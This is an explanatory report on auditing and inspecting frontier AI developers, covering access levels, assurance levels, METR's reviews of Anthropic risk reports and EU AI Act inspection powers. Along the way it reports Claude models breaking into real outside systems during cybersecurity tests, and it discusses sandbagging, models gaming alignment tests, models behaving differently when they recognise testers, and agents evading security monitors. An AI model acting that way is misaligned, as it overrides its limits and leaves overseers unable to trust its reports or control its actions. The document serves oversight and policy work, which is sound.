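# Inspecting AI systems and deciding which AI harms to pursue first

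## What does inspecting an AI system mean, and which harms is it meant to prevent?

Inspecting an AI system means examining the system, or the company that develops it, with legal authority or agreed access to look inside, ask questions and run tests. The inspector may be a government official or a private auditor. Much of the debate concerns frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models, because hospitals, banks and software firms build products on the same few models and inherit any faults in them.

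Other industries acquired outside checks long ago, often after a disaster. American drug makers did not need approval to sell a medicine until after one product, sulfanilamide, killed over 100 people in 1937. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues recount this history in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) and judge that AI still gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, food supply chains and company accounts. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes existing checks on AI as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Governments and companies still have to decide what outside inspectors should see and who should send them. No authority can pursue every complaint, so someone also has to decide which harms come first.

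### Five words for checking

*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American civil liberties group, found that people in the field often use "audit", "evaluation", "assurance" and "red-teaming" interchangeably. Red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weak points, can itself refer to two different tasks. One is searching for unknown harms, which needs a broad mix of testers who are free to choose what to try. The other is testing a particular safeguard, which may need specialists and a fixed protocol. A company that orders red-teaming without specifying which task it wants may well get the wrong one.

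An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. For example, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. An evaluation produces a measurement, and someone else may still have to decide whether it is good enough.

In an *audit*, the auditor gathers evidence and judges how far the company meets requirements that both sides know beforehand. This definition comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes for all industries. The requirements can include the company's own claims. For example, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits to reach the lowest of their AI Assurance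 Levels, a proposed four-step scale of how much confidence an audit can support.

*Inspection* traditionally implies a visit from an official. The OECD's *Regulatory Enforcement and Inspections* (2014), a set of principles, applies the word to any visit or check by authorised officials on products, premises, activities or documents. For AI, the word needs a broader meaning because much of the access so far rests on agreement rather than law. The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI have examined models before release, and in a few of these collaborations government testers have been able to read a model's written reasoning or the developer's internal documents.

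An *investigation* starts from an event or a suspicion, and the investigator asks what happened and who is responsible. The US National Transportation Safety Board, for example, may investigate when a self-driving car crashes, as it does with aircraft. *Certification* comes at the end of the process, when an independent body states publicly that a product or company meets a requirement. A laboratory certifies a hiring tool if it tests the tool against a published limit on bias and states under its own name that the tool meets that limit. If the vendor makes the statement itself, ISO calls it a declaration. Neither statement is a legal guarantee.

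### Who does the checking

The weight given to a test can depend heavily on who runs it. In a first-party check, the company examines itself, as when its in-house AI ethics team reviews a product. A check by a consultant under the company's control is also first-party. In a second-party check, a customer examines the product, as when a police department tests a facial recognition system for bias before buying it. A third-party check is done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the product. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of US Food and Drug Administration officials auditing a medical AI tool before it reaches the market.

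Sources draw the boundaries between these numbered categories differently. ISO lists regulators as second-party examples because they stand in for users, so the same drug officials fall into different categories depending on the textbook. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) classifies auditors only by whether they have a contract with the company, which makes even the "independent auditors" of the European Union's Digital Services Act internal. A contract gives auditors access. Those without one choose their own targets and methods, but they struggle to get information and have little protection if the company retaliates.

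### Why a company's own report may not be enough

Frontier developers already test their models and publish results, usually in documents called system cards. But the company that decides whether a model is safe enough to release is also racing to release it. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a launch date. Raji and colleagues report that, in older cases, Google dismissed internal researchers and blocked their criticism of large language models, which turned out to be central to its product plans, and Facebook reportedly suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. A team that chooses which tests to run and which to report can mislead readers even if everything it publishes is accurate.

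Publishing more would help only up to a point, because companies have good reason to withhold some of the evidence. For example, an exact account of how a safeguard against weapons advice works would also show people how to break it. An outsider can read such material in confidence and publish only the conclusion. In *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a LessWrong forum essay, Buck calls this "evidence-laundering", a term not meant as an insult, and contrasts it with assessments that use only public facts. Those assessments can lose credibility when a company discloses little. The rating project AI Lab Watch marked Google down on security for disclosing little, and some staff at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, found the rating less credible as a result.

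AI systems can also harm people who never bought them. Raji and colleagues point out that a firm that sells software to police departments listens to those departments. The residents whom officers stop based on the software's output are not its customers. Internal reviewers tend to look at legal exposure and at what customers and regulators want, so even honest reviewers can fail to measure harms to anyone else. This is the strongest argument for outside checks because it doesn't assume bad faith, and more candour from the company would not solve the problem.

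Developers can reasonably reply that outsiders know less about a system than employees, whose privileged access lets them examine it more thoroughly. Buck, who works on outside assessments, suspects that in the most dangerous period third parties should generate only a small share of the facts that a risk analysis needs, and that the rest should come from the company. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) also finds it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Even official testers have missed serious problems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested facial recognition for years without measuring differences between demographic groups, so it overlooked that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. It took a study by the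 Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group with no official role, to expose the gap.

Outside auditors can also leak information, and an auditor who holds a developer's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) is one more target for thieves. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of frontier developers, values outside assessors for trying a different method on the same question and for adding specialists where a developer is short of them, but its members want the assessments to be secure and to happen "where appropriate". Brundage and colleagues answer that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, prospective buyers and the hired hackers who probe their security. They say a few auditors could read the most sensitive files on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

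That answer seems right about the danger of leaks, which matters more to how outsiders get access than to whether they should get it. The gap in knowledge is harder to close, which suggests having the company produce most of the evidence while outsiders check it, add some tests of their own choosing and look for what is missing.

It is still uncertain how much good inspection does. Tests by the British and American institutes before release found safety problems that developers then fixed, but it is unclear how many the companies would have caught alone. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, regulators, law firms and others, and found that only some audits led to consequences such as a recall, a redesign or a change of policy. Both camps also have something at stake. *Frontier AI Auditing* has several co-authors who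 work for organisations that assess AI models, and the Forum represents the companies being assessed.

### Nuisance, accidental and intentional harm

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines an AI harm as harm, or potential for harm, that is directly linked to the behaviour of an AI system. The harm may be tangible, like a financial loss, or intangible, like a violation of privacy. This definition covers far more harms than any authority could pursue, so an enforcer needs some way to choose which ones to pursue.

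AI harms can be roughly sorted into three kinds. A *nuisance harm* is a small loss or annoyance spread over many people, whether or not anyone intends it, such as a flood of automated spam. An *accidental harm* is an unintended injury or loss caused by a fault, good-faith misuse or weak supervision. For example, an office worker asks an AI agent to tidy a folder, and it permanently deletes critical files. An *intentional harm* is one that someone sets out to cause, as when a thief clones a woman's voice and uses it to ask her father for money.

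These three kinds can overlap because "nuisance" describes how much each person loses, while "accidental" and "intentional" describe whether anyone meant to cause the harm. For example, one event can be both a nuisance and intentional.

| | Nobody intended it | Somebody intended it |
|---|---|---|
| **Small loss to each of many people** | A shop's chatbot misquotes a delivery fee to thousands of customers | A gang sends a million AI-written scam messages and takes a few dollars from each victim |
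| **Large loss to one or a few** | An AI agent deletes a firm's only copy of its records | A thief with a cloned voice empties a pensioner's account |

A gang's scam messages are hard to rank because each complaint looks trivial. An official who ranks complaints one at a time will put them last, although the gang may have stolen more in total than a thief who used a cloned voice. Existing schemes give limited help in judging how large a harm is. CSET has left the severity and spread of harm to future versions of its framework. Brundage and colleagues compared their proposed scope for audits with 300 recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue. They found that the scope covered every case except those without a frontier system and those where the harm was slight, such as invented citations in a book.

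Harms can also be hard to classify by intent, because an AI agent may coherently pursue a goal that no human gave it. Brundage and colleagues class this as unintended behaviour because no person meant it to happen, while other researchers put loss of control in a separate category. The law mostly assigns responsibility to a person or company, which favours Brundage and colleagues' approach.

Laws address each kind of harm, and most of them predate AI. Nuisance harms fall largely under consumer protection law, rules on spam and sales calls, and public nuisance doctrine, which allows action against unreasonable interference with the public. Public authorities do much of the enforcement because few people would sue over a two-dollar loss.

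Accidental harms come under negligence and product liability. In a negligence claim, the injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the damage. Under product liability, a defect can be enough without proof of carelessness. What counts as reasonable care in deploying frontier AI remains unsettled. However, the UK's data regulator has warned that firms remain responsible for protecting personal data even when an AI system acts autonomously (Hodge, 2026, *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*).

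Intentional harms can lead to a civil claim, such as one for deceit, and to a criminal prosecution, in which the state must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, usually including a guilty state of mind. One event can lead to several kinds of legal action at once. The gang behind the scam messages commits fraud. The developer whose model wrote them did not intend to defraud anyone, so the legal question about the developer is more likely to be whether its safeguards were reasonable. Police have to pursue the gang, perhaps abroad, while an inspector can do more about the safeguards.

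### From finding a fault to fixing it

*Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2007) divides a regulator's enforcement work into detecting bad behaviour, developing a response, applying it, assessing whether it worked and modifying it. For a single case, the steps are roughly to detect, investigate, decide, sanction and follow up.

Suppose a lender's AI system wrongly turns down applicants from certain districts. Somebody at the authority has to read the complaints and notice that forty of them describe the same problem. Engineers then have to obtain the records and rerun the decisions on the version of the model that made them, which the lender may since have replaced. Lawyers decide whether the facts break a rule, and whether this case deserves their next three months more than another does. Sanctions range from a warning or an improvement notice to a fine or a prosecution, and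 when they are heavier, the company brings in its own lawyers and may appeal. After a sanction, the engineers have to test the system again to check whether the fault has been fixed.

Private auditors can do some of the early work. In the stages that Birhane and colleagues set out, an auditor looks for possible harms, sets the standard, analyses the system's performance and communicates the result. Sanctions are left to an enforcer, a public body that can investigate breaches of law and impose penalties or ask a court for them. If the number of audits grows without an increase in enforcers, a backlog of findings will build up. According to the OECD principles, inspections and enforcement "cannot be everywhere and address everything". Enforcers use the term "triage" for deciding which cases to investigate first, which to delay and which to drop.

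Inspectors get poor feedback on their choices about which harms to pursue first. Food inspectors neither cook nor eat the food, as the OECD observes in a toolkit for judging inspection systems, so a fall in food poisoning is hard to credit to them. AI inspectors have the same problem. If scams or deleted files become rarer, the cause may be better models or more cautious users, and the authority will struggle to tell which of its own steps deserved the extra staff.

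## What must an inspector see and test?

An inspector with more access can better check a developer's evidence and notice what is missing from it. An inspector who can only type questions into a chatbot learns something about the chatbot, but very little about the unreleased models the company's engineers use or how its managers decided the chatbot was safe to release.

### An audit, step by step

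An auditor and a developer start by agreeing on a claim specific enough to test. Suppose the developer says it monitors the AI agents it uses internally and catches them when they try to get around security restrictions. The auditor can't check this, because it doesn't specify which agents the monitor covers, how many attempts it misses or how soon a person finds out. A testable claim would be that the monitor reads every coding agent's session within a day and flags at least nine in ten attempts. The two sides also choose the standard for judging the company, which may be a law, good industry practice or the company's own safety policy.

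AI auditors often lack the kind of long-established rules that financial auditors work from. Companies rarely make structured, standardised claims about safety that an outsider could confirm or refute, as Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended, may only mean that training taught the model to game those tests. On such questions, an auditor has to judge an argument rather than check a fact. Engineers call a structured argument of this kind, with its evidence, a safety case.

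Next, the auditors and the company sign a contract on access, unless a law already compels the company to open its files. The contract sets which models, documents and staff the auditors can see, how long they have access, and what the company may cut from the report. Developers run many systems, including research models, previews for business partners, versions adapted for one customer and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. If the contract covers only the best-known product, the audit can be accurate and still miss the riskiest system.

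Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error: the auditor treats part of the company as if it represented the whole. The error takes other forms too. Relaxing a filter or adding a tool can make last month's test results out of date. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may help with them when another program breaks the job into many steps. And even if the public interface is well defended, thieves may be able to copy the model's weights from a poorly defended research server.

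Once access is agreed, the auditors sample records. If they read *n* randomly chosen sessions and find no problem, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of problem sessions is below roughly 3/*n*. If they read 3,000 sessions, for example, that limit is about one in 1,000. A company whose agents run a million sessions a day could still have up to about 1,000 problem sessions daily.

Finding rare failures requires a targeted search, but that search can miss some. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real outside systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests, which it had found by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff came across that set in August while assembling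 records for METR, an outside organization. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious. If each incident sat in a single transcript, a random sample of 10,000 from the 481 million would have had about a one in 12,000 chance of including any of the four. An auditor would still want to know how often Claude overlooks an incident, since the company relied on its own model to review the transcripts.

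Interviews help auditors find out which records matter. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies: "These auditors need access to people, primarily." He said that an auditor with a million documents is no better off than one with none. In the monitoring example, practice may differ from the written policy, so an auditor could ask engineers who reads the flags, what happened after the last ten, and whether anyone has switched the monitor off to meet a deadline.

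Auditors can rerun a sample of the company's own tests to check whether staff ran them as described and reported the unflattering results as well. They should also confirm that the model they are testing is the one customers use. Auditors also need new tests, such as having a red team make 300 attempts to get around the restrictions and count how many the monitor flags. If the monitor flagged 270, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 86% to 93%, so the result would not settle a claim that it catches "at least nine in ten". Buck distinguishes people who generate facts, as this red team does, from people who analyse evidence, and sees no obvious reason for one organisation to do both, since the skills seem so different. For example, the hackers who probe a company's security need not work for the group that writes the overall judgement.

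Finally, the auditors write down what they examined, what they concluded and why, how confident they are, and what the company should change. The company can correct factual errors but not negotiate the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues suggest that directors, and in some cases regulators, receive the full report, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. They also want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion to lapse if one of them fails, for example because the company has replaced a safety filter.

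Follow-up can be as simple as correcting a number. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk of its models automating research and noticed that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR expected a corrected version and published two reviews, one of the original report and one anticipating the changes, so readers could see what Anthropic had first submitted.

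### What each kind of access can reveal

Most outside evaluators get the same access as ordinary users. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that this is too little. With black-box access, an auditor can send a model queries and read its outputs. White-box access lets the auditor examine the model's weights and internal workings. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access to the data, code, documents and internal test results related to a model.

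An auditor who queries a model can prove that it does something dangerous by getting it to produce one working piece of attack code. Proving that it doesn't is harder, because a better question might have drawn out the dangerous answer, or the model may have been sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). Companies can make queries more informative without handing over the model's weights. For example, they can let auditors switch off safety filters, compare several versions of the model, read its written reasoning, and see the probability it gave to each possible next word.

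Auditors who have the weights can calculate which changes to the input push the model towards a forbidden answer, rather than guessing which wording will break a safeguard. They can also study the model's internal activity, or fine-tune it (train it a little further) to see whether an ability that seemed absent comes back. But researchers can interpret only part of what happens inside a large model, and the weights contain no record of who approved its release or what it does inside the company.

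Training records show what data went into a model and whether developers trained it on material resembling the tests. Records of computing use help auditors check whether the company has declared all its projects. If its chips ran for 100 million hours and the declared projects account for only 80 million, the auditor has to ask about the other 20 million. Both kinds of record depend on honest bookkeeping, because a company hiding a training run could also leave it out of its computing records.

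Internal deployments matter because a model can do harm without reaching a customer. Staff may give it wider permissions than customers get, and an inspector can learn only from the company's logs whether it has tampered with a test or opened files it shouldn't have. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the agents they use internally. Buck notes that METR deliberately made its results very hard to compare between companies. This makes it easier for developers to share unflattering information, but the public has a harder time telling which of the four has the biggest problem.

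An inspector needs both company records and interviews with staff to answer some questions. Between August and October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which nobody could learn by querying Claude. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks examining performance data for released and unreleased models, computing records, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

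The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models. The access was still useful in practice. METR drew on the same material in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), where it agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

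### Four levels of assurance

A reader who sees that a company "passed an audit" needs to know how thoroughly the auditors checked. Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels to show this. The level doesn't depend on whether the audit's conclusion is good or bad, so an auditor could report with very high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can see | What they could still miss |
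|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1**, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through queries, with filters on or off; its written reasoning; some internal documents and key staff | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| **AAL-2**, moderate | Months at least | Some internals of key systems; samples of training data and logs; computing records; records of decisions and incidents; staff in several departments | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
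| **AAL-3**, high | Several years | The internals of every model; any system, process or decision; relevant internal messages; continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties; tampered hardware |
| **AAL-4**, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice visits by several independent teams | Entirely new ways to cheat; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

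The levels differ most in how far the auditor has to trust the company. To check the claim about monitoring agents, an AAL-1 auditor would read a description of the monitor, talk to the person in charge and report that nothing looked glaringly wrong. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat the company's own test of the monitor and compare past incidents with the written policy, but would assume that the sampled sessions were typical. AAL-3 auditors could watch flags arrive over several years and look into any agent they chose. An AAL-4 team would also use hardware checks and surprise visits to look for agents that the company might be running on undeclared computers.

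Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 now for frontier AI in general and want the developers of the most capable models to reach AAL-2 soon. They estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. An AAL-3 or AAL-4 engagement could cost several million dollars a year. They link AAL-4 to arms control because the United States and China might need that much certainty before either would rely on the other to keep a safety agreement.

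AAL-1 is a weak baseline because its auditors take most of the company's statements at face value and their findings apply to one system for a short time. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, is an early example of an AAL-1 audit. Such audits can catch a careless company but are unlikely to catch a dishonest one, and AAL-2 audits would not reliably catch a dishonest company either.

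In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 if companies invested in standard methods and in protecting secrets. They thought early investment might also make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic included several elements of AAL-2, such as computing records, unpublished performance data and interviews. But the team studied only one question and did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. AAL-2 therefore looks feasible for a cooperative company, though it is not yet routine.

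### METR's October 2026 review

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers three ways the company's models might contribute to a catastrophe. One is misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend and may hide them. The report supports its conclusion on misalignment with eight claims. Several concern the models, which Anthropic considered unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to be broadly and severely misaligned without anyone knowing. Others concern safeguards, such as monitoring and sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), which Anthropic expected to prevent most catastrophes if a model did misbehave. One of the remaining claims is that Anthropic had considered the right threats.

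An argument like this relies on several layers of protection. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a one in ten chance that a model is misaligned, a one in ten chance that such a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and a one in ten chance that the safeguards then fail. The chance of all three is one in 1,000. An auditor who can vouch for only one layer has to allow that the others may give no protection, and so can promise only that the chance of catastrophe is at most one in ten.

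For METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on the internal version of the report and called their work relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk as of July 2026 was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

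Even this limited access let the reviewers see examples in the internal version of the report that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers could not rule out that the models were misaligned. Because they had only the report, they also could not check its statements against the underlying transcripts or ask the engineers who ran the monitor. Their reassurance will not last, because a more capable model would remove the main reason for it. Anthropic listed among the report's limitations that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

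METR had reached a similar verdict in its earlier review of the section on automated research. If the reviewers had relied only on the evidence in that report, they would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. They agreed because of evidence that had accumulated since then, including METR's own tests of the model. So twice in 2026 METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but found the company's case for it inadequate. A headline that the risk was "low" omits the second finding, which is more useful.

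The terms of publication also affect how much readers can infer from a review. Anthropic could veto the October review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions after its comments. But if a company vetoes a review, the public may never learn that it existed, so a run of published reviews with mild conclusions is weaker evidence than it looks. METR expected different terms in future. By then, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had announced that the company had begun to give a METR team employee-like access, and METR was to publish the results of its risk assessments.

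### When a model recognises the tester

Tests are useful only if a model behaves in them roughly as it does elsewhere. In August 2026 Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, working with the non-profit laboratory Transluce, reported that models act differently depending on who the user appears to be. They gave Claude models the same tasks under 280 user identities, conveyed through details such as an email address and a short memory file. The identities included 70 each of well-known AI figures, unknown people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields and ordinary Americans.

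The average effects were small. Compared with ordinary users, well-known AI figures made Claude 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just predicted, and 1.5 points less confident of solving a hard problem. Claude also graded answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. When predicting its own behaviour, it reasoned before answering 4 percentage points more often. One of the largest effects came from a safety researcher, who lowered Claude's confidence in its own predictions by 5 points, nearly eight standard deviations outside the spread among ordinary users. In a further test of 24 models from six families, reported confidence was lower with this researcher than with ordinary users in 22 models, and the drop was statistically significant in 16.

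Shifts of one or two points would not overturn most test results, and Claude refused borderline requests about as often for famous AI figures as for anyone else. Two other findings are more worrying for auditors. Unknown people with an AI employer produced a smaller shift in the same direction, so an auditor's work email address might be enough to affect a model. The newest Claude and GPT models also mentioned the user's identity in fewer than 3% of their reasoning traces, compared with 30% or even 64% for some older models. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception at 63%. Auditors who read a model's reasoning for signs that it has recognised them will mostly find nothing, even where its behaviour has changed.

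Experts disagree about what to do. Chiodo told Krywko that test environments cannot be trusted on their own and that auditors need a way to sample a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on the study, doubts that having people evaluate random AI interactions is useful, because it doesn't let them anticipate problems.

Inspectors have reason to use both real conversations and staged tests, because the two reveal different things. Real conversations show how a model treats users now, which a staged test can get wrong. But no sample of last month's conversations will include a request that nobody has yet made, and a moderate sample will usually miss a failure that happens once in ten million sessions. Auditors could use real conversations to check their staged tests. If a model refuses dangerous requests far more often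 in tests than in use, they should distrust the tests. They could also run each test under several identities, including ordinary ones, with little extra effort. Sampling real conversations would expose users' private messages to strangers unless the company first removed identifying details.

### The security cost of deep access

Outside evaluators are already targets for attackers. METR (2026) reported that in March 2026 thieves stole one of its API keys, a code that lets a program use a model, and ran up a substantial bill on public models. In May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. Theft of an unreleased model's weights would be far worse, because thieves could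 run the model without the company's safeguards.

The tests can also cause harm. All four Claude incidents that Anthropic disclosed took place in cybersecurity tests built by an outside evaluation partner. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. As is standard in such tests, the models were also running without the cyber safeguards of the released versions. An auditor who asks a company to switch off its safeguards should therefore have someone confirm, before the test starts, that the model can't reach systems outside the test.

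Several measures reduce these risks without limiting auditors to ordinary queries. Auditors can read the most sensitive files on site. They can also run approved programs on weights that stay on the company's machines, and take away only the results. Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share, although the auditors would then have to trust the summary. Casper and co-authors argue that technical, physical and legal safeguards can keep the security risks of deeper access small.

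Most audits don't need every kind of access. To check whether managers followed their own release policy, auditors need documents and interviews but not the model's weights. Looking for a hidden ability may require the weights but no customer data. Auditors who request only the access they need to check a particular claim give thieves less to steal and make it harder for a company to refuse on security grounds.

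Secrecy can also limit what the public learns after an audit. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company could not redact a finding from embedded evaluators merely because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, was still wary and told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

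A redaction that suits a company can also be justified, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it is. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended significantly on it. METR also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still can't check the missing evidence, but they know roughly how much of the argument depends on it.

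## What legal powers does a public inspector need, and who has them?

METR saw Anthropic's unpublished data because Anthropic agreed to show it, and the company could have vetoed at least one of the reviews that followed. A public inspector also has to get answers from unwilling companies. How much the inspector can learn depends on what the law lets an official demand and on the consequences for a company that refuses.

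### From asking to prosecuting

Suppose a firm sells an AI agent that handles refunds for online shops, and the agent starts paying refunds into strangers' bank accounts. An official can begin by *requesting information*, as a journalist might. This suits early questions, such as which model the agent runs on and how long the firm keeps its logs, but the firm can ignore the request.

Officials who can *compel documents* can get the logs, the test results and the message in which an engineer warned managers about the fault. They need to know roughly what to ask for, and they need to ask soon, because a firm may delete its logs after a month. Some laws therefore also let an authority order a company to keep its records. Officials who can *question staff* can fill gaps in the records, for example by asking the engineer why nobody acted on the warning.

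Inspectors who can *enter premises* can look for records that the firm left off its list, before anyone has time to remove or alter them. But an AI firm's servers are often in a rented data centre, perhaps in another country, so a right to enter the office is of little use unless inspectors can also access those servers from the firm's computers.

*Access to the model or its source code* lets the authority's engineers examine the agent itself instead of a description of it. Source code is the instructions that programmers wrote, but a model's behaviour comes mostly from its weights. If a law grants access only to source code, inspectors may read the software that passes messages to the model and learn little about why it misdirected the money. They may also need to *order tests* or run their own, perhaps with 10,000 simulated refunds in this case, because a demand for documents produces only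 the results of tests that the firm chose to run.

Once inspectors know what went wrong, they can *order changes or withdrawal*. A company can switch off a model on its own servers within minutes, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A *fine* punishes past conduct and gives companies a reason to obey the other orders. An authority can also *refer a case for prosecution*, for example if an employee had secretly directed the refunds to friends.

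This order is only approximate, because a demand for documents backed by a penalty of a million euros a day is a stronger power than a fine of a few thousand euros.

### National inspectors under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has one set of rules for AI systems, meaning products such as a hiring tool or a chatbot, and another for the general-purpose models they are built on. The Act applies to any company that puts either on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026 (CADE Project, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, 2026).

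National market surveillance authorities, the kind of body that checks toys and electrical goods, supervise most AI systems. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives them full access to the documentation and data that a company used to develop a high-risk system, remotely where appropriate. High-risk systems are those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, or in the safety parts of regulated products. Inspectors can get source code only if they show that they need it to judge compliance and that they have exhausted checks based on data and documents, or found them insufficient.

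General EU product law also lets these authorities make unannounced visits, enter business premises and buy samples under a false identity. If a system breaks the rules, the authority can give the company up to 15 working days to fix, withdraw or recall it. If the company doesn't act, the authority can take the system off its national market.

For now, though, these inspectors have few rules to enforce. The amendments postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). A ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent applies from 2 December 2026.

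A national inspector may also find that the fault lies in a model made by another company. Suppose a Danish authority is examining a hiring tool built on an American model, and the tool's maker knows little about how the model works. If the authority has tried every other way to get the information it needs, it can ask the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to obtain it. The AI Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this split between national authorities and the AI Office could delay action when an AI agent causes problems, since an agent may involve a model from one company, tools from another and a customer at a third.

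### What the AI Office can do

The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office sole charge of most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and of AI systems that form part of very large online platforms. A chatbot that runs on its maker's own model would usually qualify. The AI Office has nearly the full range of powers over these systems. It can inspect remotely or on site, demand explanations, order a company to keep its data and bring in outside auditors. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compared the inspection powers in a draft to the competition-law powers the Commission uses to raid suspected cartels.

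If a company refuses an inspection, the AI Office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with yearly sales of €10 billion, that is about €1.4 million a day. Where national law requires a judge's approval to enter a building, the judge may check that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not question whether the inspection is necessary or demand the AI Office's case file. Only the EU's Court of Justice can review the legality of the decision to inspect.

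The powers over the models themselves come from a different part of the Act, Articles 91 to 93. They are narrower in one respect, because they don't include a right to enter premises or question employees in person. The AI Office could therefore inspect a developer's European office to learn about its chatbot, but would have to ask in writing about the model the chatbot runs on.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the office's powers over models as a series of steps that officials can escalate through. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 91*, officials can request the technical records that model providers must keep and any other information they need to judge compliance. The provider must answer, and it remains responsible for an incomplete or misleading reply even if its lawyers wrote it.

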